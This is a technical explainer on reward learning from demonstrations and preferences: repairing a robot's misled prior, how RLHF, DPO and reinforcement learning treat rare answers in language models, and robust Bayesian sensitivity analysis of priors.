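To identify irrelevant features, the robot asks OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ten times whether each feature is irrelevant and takes the majority vote. If eight of the ten votes are for "irrelevant", the new prior's precision for that feature is 80% of the median for well-taught features. The new prior also drops correlations between the three groups, so evidence about a well-taught feature no longer shifts the weight of a neglected one before the queries begin.

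The delivery robot's prior, half on θ = 0 and half on θ = 0.5, shows how much difference this can make. A Gaussian with the same mean and spread is centred at 0.25 and has a standard deviation of 0.25. The true value, θ = 2, is seven standard deviations from the centre, where the density is about 44 billion times lower than at the peak. If the robot labels distance as underspecified, it sets the precision to zero, which makes θ = 2 as plausible as θ = 0.25 before the first query. The range of weights the robot allows must still include θ = 2.

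The simulated tests used a coffee task and a task in which the arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. Each task had four relevant features and four distractors. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two relevant features. There were 20 combinations in all, each run five times. Merker and colleagues scored each method by the true reward of the 20 trajectories it ranked highest.

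The rebuilt prior beat the standard method, which keeps the prior learned from demonstrations unchanged, by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove task, when the demonstrator had ignored both the distance to the person and which way the utensil pointed.

Other variants help show where the gain came from. The Gaussian approximation by itself did worse than the standard method, so the edits had to make up for that loss. Shrinking only the irrelevant features helped, but less than the full method, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features. The full method also learned faster than a robot that kept the old prior and aimed its questions at those features. Asking about the neglected features doesn't remove a wrong belief about them, so the robot has to use answers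 to correct it.

### When the robot sorts a feature wrongly

If the robot labels a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discards good evidence. The centre of the prior for that feature's weight returns to zero, so the robot starts out worse than it would with the correct labels. This happened with height above the table in the coffee task, and the robot had to relearn from queries what the demonstrations had already taught it.

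Other sorting errors could do more lasting harm. If the robot labels a neglected feature as well taught, it keeps the misleading prior and has little reason to ask about the feature. If it labels a relevant feature as irrelevant, it concentrates the prior around zero, much as the distracted user's demonstrations did. Users with unusual concerns face the greatest risk, because the prompt has the language model judge what "a typical human" would consider necessary and answer "irrelevant" in unclear cases.

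The accompanying user study avoided these errors by supplying the correct labels in every condition. Twelve people answered ten queries in each of two coffee tasks, with either the old or the rebuilt prior, and with or without a message naming the feature to focus on. The rebuilt prior and the message each improved the learned reward significantly, by similar amounts, and the combination worked best. Everyone started from the same demonstrations, which came from a simulated demonstrator that completely ignored one feature. The study is therefore good evidence that real people's answers produce a better learned reward when the prior has been repaired correctly, but it does not test whether a robot can diagnose real people's demonstrations.

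The message reduced the participants' workload, but in simulations where the demonstrator had neglected only one feature, performance with the message peaked after a few queries and then declined. Answers about a single feature don't show how to trade it off against the others. As that feature's weight grew, the other weights shrank because the length of the weight vector was limited. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the message as the robot learns, but they have not tested when to do so.

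They also learned rewards in simulation and then ran the resulting behaviour on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to a cat (represented by a box in the simulation), ten queries under the standard method did not correct the mistake, and the knife passed much closer to the cat than it did with the rebuilt prior. When the demonstrations had neglected where the knife pointed, both methods did about equally well, because the available trajectories varied widely in that respect and so gave the robot plenty of informative comparisons to offer.

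The diagnosis relies on neglected features varying from one demonstration to the next, as they always did with the simulated demonstrators. A consistent mistake produces no such variation. If the delivery robot's user takes the fast route in all ten demonstrations, distance from people does not vary, so the robot is likely to label it as well taught and keep the prior that all but rules out θ = 2. The same can happen if the training environment holds a feature constant, which Merker and colleagues mention as a cause of underspecification. The robot also cannot flatten its prior over a feature missing from its list, such as noise.

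## Does the same thing happen when language models learn from examples and then from preferences?

Developers train chatbots in two steps that resemble DemPref's. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for any prompt it gives every possible answer some probability. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example answers, much as a robot learns from demonstrations. People then compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to adjust the model's probabilities. If training on the examples makes a good answer extremely unlikely, the comparisons may fail to restore its probability. But the prior here is over answers rather than reward functions, which changes the errors that feedback can correct.

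### A prior over answers

Researchers call the fine-tuned model the reference policy, π_ref. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model r to people's comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. They then look for a policy π that maximises

(average reward under π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here β is not a person's reliability, which is 1 throughout this section. It is the price, in units of reward, of each nat by which the policy departs from the reference. Without this penalty, the best policy would always give the answer with the highest score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that with the penalty the best policy is

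π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and put the result into the objective. The objective becomes β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π\*), which is largest when π equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for agents that take many steps.

The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood, but additional data affect it differently. Each answer from the delivery robot's user multiplied the odds, so enough answers could overcome any prior above zero. In RLHF, more comparisons only make r more accurate, so exp(r(y)/β) settles at a fixed value and the reference policy keeps its influence however many comparisons people make.

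Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of one in a million, and all the other answers share the same lower reward. With β = 0.1, the answer becomes as likely as all the others combined if its reward is higher by 0.1 × ln(1,000,000), or about 1.38. With that advantage, people would prefer it to any one of the others 80% of the time. With β = 1, the same advantage would only raise its probability to four in a million.

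Suppose a language model picks the delivery robot's route. It has learned from the distracted user's demonstrations to choose the careful route once in a million deliveries, though that route's true reward is higher by 1. Even if the reward model is exactly right, the best policy at β = 0.1 takes the careful route only 2% of the time. If the model had learned from the demonstrations to choose that route 1% of the time, the best policy would take it 99.6% of the time.

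### Why rare answers stay rare

A language model turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every finite answer therefore has a nonzero probability, unless the developers cut off the least likely tokens when they sample. But many correct answers are so improbable that sampling will practically never produce them.

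If people compare 100,000 pairs of sampled answers, there is an 82% chance that a one-in-a-million answer appears in none of them. The reward model then has to score that answer by its resemblance to others. Even if the score is correct, reinforcement learning mainly reinforces answers that the policy generates during training, so the policy is unlikely to learn this one unless it generates it then. A robot that learns only from its own deliveries has the same problem if it never tries the careful route.

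Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare a behavior can be in the training examples before reinforcement learning fails to reinforce it. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million games in which a key usually opens a chest. After the key has failed twice, a hammer is more likely to work, and the researchers controlled how often the games showed a player switching to it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for leaving the room in time.

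When the games showed the switch in one of 23 such decisions, nine out of ten runs learned it if the model made its attempts in small groups. When the games showed it in at most one of 232, none of 90 runs learned it. Training even lowered the hammer's small initial probability by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

This happens because the algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, the group provides no signal. If each attempt has probability q of switching to the hammer and winning, a group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Adding up this probability over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of groups with such a success, which the researchers can calculate before training.

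A run had even odds of learning the switch when it could expect about 35 successes during training. With four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the one-in-232 switch, so its rarity had not made it impossible to learn. The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and to models with at most 85 million parameters.

### When the policy doubles as the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model by rearranging the formula for the best policy:

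r(y) = β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·ln Z

Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so the last term cancels. Developers can then train π directly, so that the rewards it implies fit people's choices. This works perfectly if π can assign any probabilities to the possible answers. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so most reward functions don't match any policy it can represent, and DPO converges to a pseudo-true reward instead.

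RLHF is limited to the same policies as DPO but learns the reward separately. In the three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues, DPO ranked the second-best response above the best one because very few comparisons included the best one. With unlimited data, a separate reward model would still learn all three rewards, and RLHF would move probability towards the best response. If β = 10 and the reference policy picks all three equally often, the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.97 under DPO and rises to about 1.02 under RLHF.

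Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implied reward of each response in the data and penalises offsets that would change the policy RLHF would choose. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The experiment does not show how much of AuxDPO's gain came from removing the misspecification.

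### What the reference policy has to cover

DPO can also fail because of answers that the comparisons leave out. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO has no performance guarantee without global coverage. Global coverage means that the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) stays below some constant C for every answer y and every policy π that training might produce.

Their counterexample has three answers, and the reference policy never gives the third. Suppose the first two each have a true reward of 0 and a reference probability of 50%. With β = 0.1, a policy that gives each of them 45.2% of the time implies a reward of −0.01 for both, which is very close to the true value. But the policy gives the third answer the remaining 9.5% of the time, and nobody has compared that answer with the others. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, and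 so is the penalty. If the third answer instead had a reference probability of one in a million, as a softmax would allow, the divergence would be only one nat and the penalty 0.1. The practical harm therefore depends mostly on how bad the third answer is.

RLHF can detect this drift because it calculates the penalty on answers that the current policy generates. Song and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy from the reference is at most 2R/β. RLHF therefore needs coverage only for policies within that limit. This condition is weaker, but it may not help much. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, and the best policy can make an answer up to 485 million times more likely than the reference does. Their bound on the lost reward grows in proportion to the largest such ratio.

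They also tested HyPO, a hybrid method that combines DPO with a penalty on freshly generated answers. On a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarises online posts, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO. Its divergence from the reference policy was also lower, at 49 compared with 69.

Gopalan and colleagues object that coverage is not enough, because in their example the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third and DPO still fails. Both results hold because Song and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the rewards DPO implies are close to the true ones on average, which is impossible when the policy class cannot express rewards close to the true ones.

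Limited policies can also help, because comparing two answers can change the scores of others. In an example from Song and colleagues, three answers have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the policy scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. Suppose people compare only the second and third answers and prefer the second. The policy can fit this only by giving more weight to the first feature than to the second, which helps the first answer most. If the second answer's score rises by one relative to the third's, the first answer's probability rises from 33% to 67%, although nobody compared it, and the second's falls to 24%. This is an improvement if the true rewards are also a weighted sum of these features, and a mistake otherwise.

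### Does reinforcement learning reach beyond the base model?

The largest body of evidence on rare answers comes from tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the reward comes from a program that checks whether an answer is right, not from human preferences. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on these rewards finds new solutions or only makes existing ones more frequent.

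Researchers who compare a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning usually measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained model always solves the first and never the second. At k = 1, the trained model scores 50% and the base model 5%. At k = 100, the trained model still scores 50%, but the base model scores 99.4%.

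Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern with several model families, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead of its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. One base model gave at least one correct answer with valid reasoning on 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved.

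Exact optimisation with a KL penalty would not cause such losses. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the formula for π\* multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every problem. The losses must therefore come from how training approximates this optimum. It samples a limited number of answers, and changes on one problem affect others. Most of Yue and colleagues' training runs had no KL penalty. When they added a small one, pass@1 was about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

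The main challenge came from *ProRL* (2025), in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue that longer training lets a model solve some problems that the base model misses even with extensive sampling. According to Wu and colleagues, ProRL's training recipe includes a KL penalty and periodically resets the reference policy to the current one. Training after a reset applies the factor exp(r/β) again. In the delivery example, if each round reached its optimum, the probability of the careful route would rise from one in a million to 2% after the first round and 99.8% after the second.

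*The Invisible Leash?* shares four of its eight authors with *ProRL*. It compares a later ProRL model with its base model question by question, using at least 1,024 samples for each.

| Questions | Both models solved | Only ProRL solved | Only the base model solved | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| Other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

ProRL therefore gained 48 questions and lost 175. It enabled the model to solve new problems in a few kinds of puzzle, including one type of graph colouring. On another graph-colouring test, it raised success on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the base model also solved every problem given 2,048 attempts. Some of the gains and losses may be due to chance, because a model can miss a problem it solves only once in several thousand tries.

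Evidence from 2026 also suggests that most released models solve few problems that their base models couldn't. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with their base models, using eight answers per problem. After subtracting problems that the trained models no longer solved, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or making fewer mistakes. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% still counted as new after Yang resampled or read the answers.

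### How new solutions can emerge

Controlled experiments show that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve kinds of problems it consistently failed before. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch to shorten strings of letters by fixed rules. The base model failed the 32 hardest test problems in all 1,024 attempts, because solving them one rule at a time took more tokens than the limit allowed. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one step, such as replacing "bae" with "a" without going through "bc". The paper reports a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pre-trained model, on logic circuits.

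*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model can solve new problems by getting better at steps it already knows. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. A model that improves at these steps on easier problems can therefore start to solve hard ones that it never solved during training.

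However, a model that knows the individual steps can still fail to learn how to combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on strings of digits but never showed them how to combine the two. None solved any of 150 combined problems, with 64 attempts at each. After the same reinforcement learning, two models still solved none, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, succeeded 48% of the time. Qu found that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning. Training one of the failed models on 100 examples of combined problems raised its success rate to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%.

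These results help reconcile the two sides. Reinforcement learning can build new solutions when the model occasionally succeeds at steps toward them, but most released models seem to have been trained mainly on problems they could already solve. Pass@k can also fall while a model learns to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that during training, models became able to solve some problems the base model had failed 256 times, but stopped solving a growing number of others.

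Supervised examples do not depend on what the model samples. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of questions the model could solve on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. Yue and colleagues also found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions expanded the range of problems it could solve.

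Human preferences can make a rare answer even harder to learn, because a reward model may give too low a score to a kind of answer that people have never compared, whereas a program can grade a correct proof the first time it appears. However, preferences can reward partial progress, which an all-or-nothing check cannot. People who prefer more distance from pedestrians would favour a slightly wider route, and repeated rounds of comparison could lead the model to the careful route in small steps. This works only if the intermediate routes are common enough to sample and each is better than the last. If a slightly wider route is much slower and only the full detour is worth the delay, the comparisons will lead the model back to the fast route.

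## How far could the conclusion move if the prior is slightly wrong?

A designer can check how much the robot's conclusions depend on the demonstrations, even though the designer rarely knows whether the demonstrations have misled it. Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Most commonly, the analyst replaces the single prior with a class of priors, applies Bayes' rule to each, and reports the lowest and highest posterior answers. The exact choice of prior hardly matters if this range is narrow, but a wide range means the answer depends on something that neither the demonstrations nor the preference queries have settled.

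### A class of priors instead of one

The most common choice is the ε-contamination class, which contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε)·π₀ + ε·q

Here π₀ is the base prior, which for the delivery robot puts half its probability on θ = 0 and half on θ = 0.5. The share of the prior that the analyst thinks may be wrong is ε, between 0 and 1. The contamination q is the distribution that replaces that share, and in the simplest version it can be any distribution. According to Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, Huber first used the class for this purpose in 1973. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, extended it to more restricted kinds of contamination.

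Let A be the event that θ is greater than 1, which makes the careful route the right one. Three quantities determine the range of its posterior probability:

- L(θ) is the likelihood of θ, given all the user's answers so far.
- m is the average of L(θ) under the base prior, and m(A) is the part of that average contributed by values in A. Statisticians call m the evidence.
- S(A) is the highest likelihood of any value in A, and S(not A) is the highest outside it.

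Under a prior with contamination q, the posterior probability of A is

[(1 − ε)·m(A) + ε·a] / [(1 − ε)·m + ε·(a + b)]

where a is the part of the average likelihood under q that comes from A, and b is the rest. This fraction rises with a and falls with b. To make it as large as possible, q should therefore put everything on the value in A that best explains the answers, so that a = S(A) and b = 0. To make it as small as possible, q should put everything on the best value outside A. The two ends of the range are

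highest P(A) = [(1 − ε)·m(A) + ε·S(A)] / [(1 − ε)·m + ε·S(A)]

lowest P(A) = (1 − ε)·m(A) / [(1 − ε)·m + ε·S(not A)]

Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, gives these formulas and traces an equivalent one to Huber.

### The delivery robot's range

Suppose that ε = 0.1 and that the user picks the careful route in 7 of the first 10 answers. The likelihood of these answers is 0.000040 if θ = 0 and 0.000264 if θ = 0.5, so m is 0.000152. The best value in A is θ = 1.85, at which the model predicts exactly 70% "careful" answers, and its likelihood is 0.00222. The base prior gives A no probability, so m(A) is zero and

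highest P(A) = 0.1 × 0.00222 / (0.9 × 0.000152 + 0.1 × 0.00222) ≈ 0.62

The lowest value is zero. The table shows how the range changes if the user keeps picking the careful route 70% of the time. For comparison, the last column uses a base prior that gives θ = 2 a probability of 1% and splits the rest evenly between 0 and 0.5.

| Answers | "Careful" | Range of P(A), base excludes θ = 2 | Range of P(A), base gives θ = 2 a probability of 1% |
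|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| 10 | 7 | 0 to 0.62 | 0.08 to 0.64 |
| 20 | 14 | 0 to 0.94 | 0.25 to 0.94 |
| 40 | 28 | 0 to 0.999 | 0.68 to 0.999 |

Without this analysis, the robot would report after 20 answers that θ is 0.5 with 98% probability. That confidence depends on the base prior, because moving 10% of the prior elsewhere can make the opposite conclusion 94% probable. Such a shift can also change which route the robot should take. After 10 answers, the fast route is better by 0.57 units on average under the base prior, but if 10% of the prior moves to θ = 2, the careful route is better by 0.40 units.

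The range widens only because the answers contradict the prior, so widening is a useful warning sign. If the user had picked the careful route in 3 of 10 answers, roughly as the base prior predicts, the upper end would have fallen from 0.10 to 0.05. After 6 of 20, it would have fallen to 0.02.

More answers cannot close the gap, however, because the class includes priors that exclude A, such as the base prior itself, and under those priors A's probability stays at zero. The lower end can rise only if every prior in the class gives A some probability, as in the last column.

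### How far the upper end can be trusted

The upper end comes with a guarantee that does not depend on the base prior. Suppose that the user follows the Bradley–Terry model with the assumed β. If θ* is the user's true value, the ratio m/L(θ*) has an average of at most 1 over the answers the user might give. This is essentially the property that kept the average of the inverse posterior constant for Thompson sampling. The ratio therefore has at most a one-in-c chance of reaching c or more, and the upper probability of θ* can fall to a low level γ only if the ratio is large. Working this through gives

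chance that the upper probability of θ* falls to γ or less ≤ [(1 − ε)/ε] × [γ/(1 − γ)]

With ε = 0.1, there is at most a 9% chance that the upper probability of the true value will fall to 1%. Walley proves that if ε is at least 10/19, slightly more than a half, the chance that this upper probability will fall to γ is at most γ, for any γ up to 0.1. The guarantee holds even if the base prior puts all its probability on a single wrong value, as long as that value does not make the answers impossible. It also holds however the robot decides when to stop asking.

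So an analyst who starts from a badly wrong prior will seldom dismiss the true value. But the result covers only values the robot can represent. If the robot lacks a feature, q cannot move probability to a reward function that includes it. For example, the user who also disliked noise answered exactly as if θ were 3.5. With a base prior spread over all values of θ, the range for "θ is greater than 3" would narrow towards 1, although that user's θ is 2. A narrow range can therefore result from a missing feature as well as from good evidence.

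### More realistic contaminations

Allowing any contamination may be too permissive, because the extreme priors put a tenth of their probability on one exact value that nobody would have named before seeing the answers. Berger and Berliner therefore also studied symmetric unimodal (single-peaked) contaminations, and contaminations that leave the whole prior unimodal. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, worked out the ranges of posterior means, variances and probabilities when the contamination must be unimodal.

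With such limits, the range is often very narrow if the data agree with the prior. In an example from Sivaganesan, the base prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, the measurement error has variance 1, and ε is 0.1. If the measurement is 1, the base prior's 95% posterior interval has a posterior probability between 94.5% and 95.1% under every prior in the class. If the measurement is 3, which is further from what the base prior predicts, the range is 86.1% to 96.3%.

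For the delivery robot, a unimodal analysis needs a smooth base prior, such as the normal approximation used earlier, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.25. After 20 answers, 14 of them "careful", this prior gives A a posterior probability of about 0.04. With arbitrary contamination, that probability can range from 0.01 to 0.93. If the contamination must peak at 0.25, as the base prior does, the range is 0.02 to 0.84. The extreme contamination can no longer form a spike at 1.85, so it spreads evenly from 0.25 to about 2.5 and puts some of its probability on values that fit the answers badly. The range is slightly narrower but still shows that the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and the priors that produce it are much more plausible.

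Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, point out that people are usually less sure about the tails of a prior than about its centre. They therefore let ε vary, and suggest raising it from 0.1 in the centre to 0.4 in the tails. In one of their examples, the prior puts half its probability in a central interval and a quarter on each side. When the observation is 0.5, the range for the probability that an unknown quantity is below zero is 0.18 wide with ε = 0.2 everywhere, and 0.12 wide with ε = 0 in the centre and 0.5 in the tails. Doubt about the tails makes sense for a robot, since demonstrations give the least information about values far from those they seem to support.

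Their method keeps the total probability of each interval fixed and lets the contamination move probability only within an interval, which would be a serious limitation here. If the designer divides the values of θ at 1, the base prior gives the upper interval zero probability, and so does every other prior in the class. The range for A is then exactly 0 to 0, which looks perfectly robust because every prior in the class shares the base prior's error. The designer should therefore not use the suspect demonstrations to fix any interval's probability.

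### Measuring small changes

Instead of computing a full range, the analyst can ask how fast the posterior moves as ε rises from zero. When the base prior excludes A, moving a tiny share ε of the prior to the best value in A raises the posterior probability of A by about

ε × S(A)/m

The factor S(A)/m is a derivative, the change in the conclusion per unit of contamination. It is about 15 after 10 answers, 139 after 20 and 10,000 after 40. If the answers had matched the prior, it would have been 0.5 after 10 answers and 0.2 after 20.

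A derivative describes only very small changes. After 20 answers, a factor of 139 implies that moving 1% of the prior would raise the probability of A by 1.39, which is impossible. The exact increase is 0.58. Moreno and colleagues also find a derivative hard to interpret by itself and recommend using it for comparisons, such as finding which interval of the prior matters most. In their example, the central interval matters most whether measured by derivatives or by full ranges, but the derivatives are easier to compute.

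The derivative is large because the evidence is small. When the likelihood is scaled so that its highest value is 1, the evidence after 20 answers is 1/139. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves that a small change in the prior changes the posterior by at most a constant times the size of the change. This constant grows as the evidence shrinks, which allows the posterior to become more sensitive to the prior. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, add lower bounds showing that, in general, this sensitivity must increase as the evidence shrinks.

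Sensitivity can therefore be high even when the prior includes the truth. With one unknown and a prior that is smooth around the true value, the derivative grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers, because the likelihood concentrates in an ever smaller region. When the prior excludes the truth, the derivative grows exponentially, by a factor of almost ten for every ten answers in this example, so its growth rate is more informative than its size.

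Power-scaling is a check that takes less computation. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, raise the prior to a power α close to 1. A power above 1 strengthens the prior and a power below 1 weakens it. They do the same to the likelihood, which is like having more or less data. The software reweights the samples it already has instead of fitting the model again. It then measures how far the posterior moves per doubling of α, on a scale where 0.05 is the suggested threshold for concern. For a standard normal distribution, this threshold corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.3 standard deviations.

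| Changing the prior's strength | Changing the likelihood's strength | Usual diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Little effect | Clear effect | The data dominate |
| Clear effect | Clear effect | The prior and the data conflict |
| Clear effect | Little effect | The data say little compared with the prior |

In a regression that predicts body fat from thirteen measurements, the check flagged only the coefficient for wrist circumference, with scores of 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood. Wrist circumference varies so little that a prior meant to be vague was restrictive. After Kallioinen and colleagues rescaled the priors, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the check no longer flagged the coefficient.

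For the delivery robot, the result depends on how the prior rules out θ = 2. With the normal prior, the posterior mean of θ after 20 answers is 0.62. Squaring the prior lowers it to 0.46, and squaring the likelihood raises it to 0.85. Both shifts are larger than 0.3 standard deviations and in opposite directions, which indicates a conflict between the prior and the answers.

With the original prior, the check finds no problem. The two values have equal probability, and they still do after both are raised to the same power. The probability of θ = 2 also stays at zero, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. The robot's posterior responds to the likelihood but not to the prior, as expected when a model has no problem. Power-scaling can therefore detect a true value far out in the tail of a prior, but not one that the prior excludes. Kallioinen and colleagues acknowledge that the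 check can reveal only sensitivity to changes in the prior's strength, and they warn against adjusting priors until the warnings stop.

### The prior that fits best

Berger and Berliner focused mainly on a different use of the class, picking the prior that makes the observed data most probable. They call this the Type-II maximum likelihood prior. With arbitrary contamination, it puts the free share ε on whichever value best explains the answers. For the delivery robot, that value is θ = 1.85 after both 10 and 20 answers, because the user picked the careful route 70% of the time in each case. This value lies in A, so the posterior probability of A equals the upper end of the range, which is 0.62 after 10 answers and 0.94 after 20.

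The improvement in fit is another sign that the base prior excludes the true reward function. After 10 answers, the chosen prior makes the answers 2.4 times as probable as the base prior does, and after 20, 15 times as probable. If the user had picked the careful route in only 3 of 10 answers, the improvement would have been 1%. Unlike power-scaling, this method can find values that the base prior excludes, and it identifies the value that fits best.

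Choosing the best-fitting prior uses the answers twice, first to select the prior and then to update it. If a few answers were misleading by chance, the robot would put its contamination on the wrong value and then treat the same answers as evidence for that value. The best-fitting prior is therefore more useful for finding what the base prior lacks than for deciding how sure the robot should be.

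### Can almost identical priors give opposite answers?

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, raise an objection to the whole approach. They prove that, under weak conditions, a tiny change to a Bayesian model can produce almost any posterior, however much data there is. If so, the range of possible conclusions is always as wide as possible, and reporting it tells the analyst nothing.

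In *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*, Owhadi and Scovel (2013) give an example of estimating the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation very close to one half. The first model is a family of distributions indexed by a parameter between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and it gives a posterior mean of one half. The second model differs only within a tiny interval around the observation, where it divides the probability density by a billion unless the parameter is at least 0.999. The observation is then almost impossible for any smaller value, so the posterior concentrates above 0.999 and its mean is close to 1. The narrower the interval, the closer the two models are in total variation distance. Owhadi and Scovel note that telling apart two models at a distance of one in a billion would take an absurd amount of data.

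This is compatible with Sprungk's proof that small changes have small effects, because the two results take their limits in a different order. Sprungk fixes the data and the likelihood, then makes the change to the prior smaller and smaller. Owhadi and colleagues fix the size of the change, then suppose that the analyst records the data more and more precisely. The probability of any particular observation (the evidence) then shrinks towards zero, so a fixed change to the prior can eventually outweigh it.

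Preference answers mostly avoid this problem, because each has only two possible values and cannot become more precise. Owhadi and colleagues report that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. Demonstrations are more vulnerable, since a trajectory is a continuous path that a robot can record very finely. Hong and colleagues' contrived example works in much the same way, with a demonstrator who overvalues a tiny interval of actions that happens to contain the one demonstrated. The brittleness theorems therefore give more reason to distrust the prior than the preference answers that come after it.

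Even two-valued answers can add up to a problem. Owhadi and colleagues calculate what happens if the analyst knows the probability of each observation only to within a factor γ. In their example, the highest posterior probability after n observations is

1 / (1 + 1/γ²ⁿ)

so errors can multiply the odds by up to γ² per observation. With γ = 1.1 and 20 observations, that is a factor of 45. If the robot's model of the user could be wrong by 10% in a different way for each answer, 20 answers might provide much less evidence than they appear to. To reach this worst case, though, every error would have to favour the same conclusion given the answer that the user actually gave.

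Critics can therefore reply that the worst models are contrived, because someone has to design them after seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues answer that this is true of all such analyses, so anyone who dismisses their examples for that reason must dismiss robust Bayesian analysis too. They have a point, since the contamination at θ = 1.85 was also chosen after seeing the answers. But that contamination is a more plausible belief about what a user wants than a probability density with a gap exactly where the observation fell, which isn't plausible at all. An analyst who limits the class to credible priors can keep the contamination and exclude the gap. As another remedy, Owhadi and Scovel suggest computing robustness for the worst case before seeing the data.

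When the prior excludes the truth, a small change to the prior can still change the conclusion, whatever the remedy. *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2014) gives an example in which the true distribution lies outside the support of the prior. Moving a share ε of the prior to the neighbourhood of the truth changes the prior by at most ε in total variation distance. However small ε is, the new posterior converges to the truth with enough data, while the original posterior never does.

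The delivery robot is in this position. It never takes the careful route under its original prior, but if one millionth of the prior probability moves to θ = 2, it will eventually take that route after enough answers. No realistic amount of checking beforehand could tell the two priors apart. The instability here is a real feature of the robot's situation that the designer needs to know about, so brittleness is not a reason to ignore a wide range of possible conclusions.

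### Can the class be too wide to learn anything?

The opposite objection is inertia. If ε = 1, the class contains every possible prior, including one that is certain of A and one that excludes it. The range for A then runs from 0 to 1 before the first answer and stays there however many answers the user gives. A designer may be tempted to widen the class for safety, but at some point the user's answers no longer narrow the range.

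Walley shows that this point is further away than one might expect. In one example, someone draws a marble from a bag six times, putting it back each time, and gets red once. The base prior is uniform over the proportion of red marbles. With ε = 10/19, which lets more than half of the prior vary, the probability that at least half the marbles are red lies between 0.015 and 0.458. The uniform prior alone gives 0.0625. With one red marble in 12 draws, the upper end falls to 0.042. The class of priors still allows a firm conclusion, but only after about twice as many draws.

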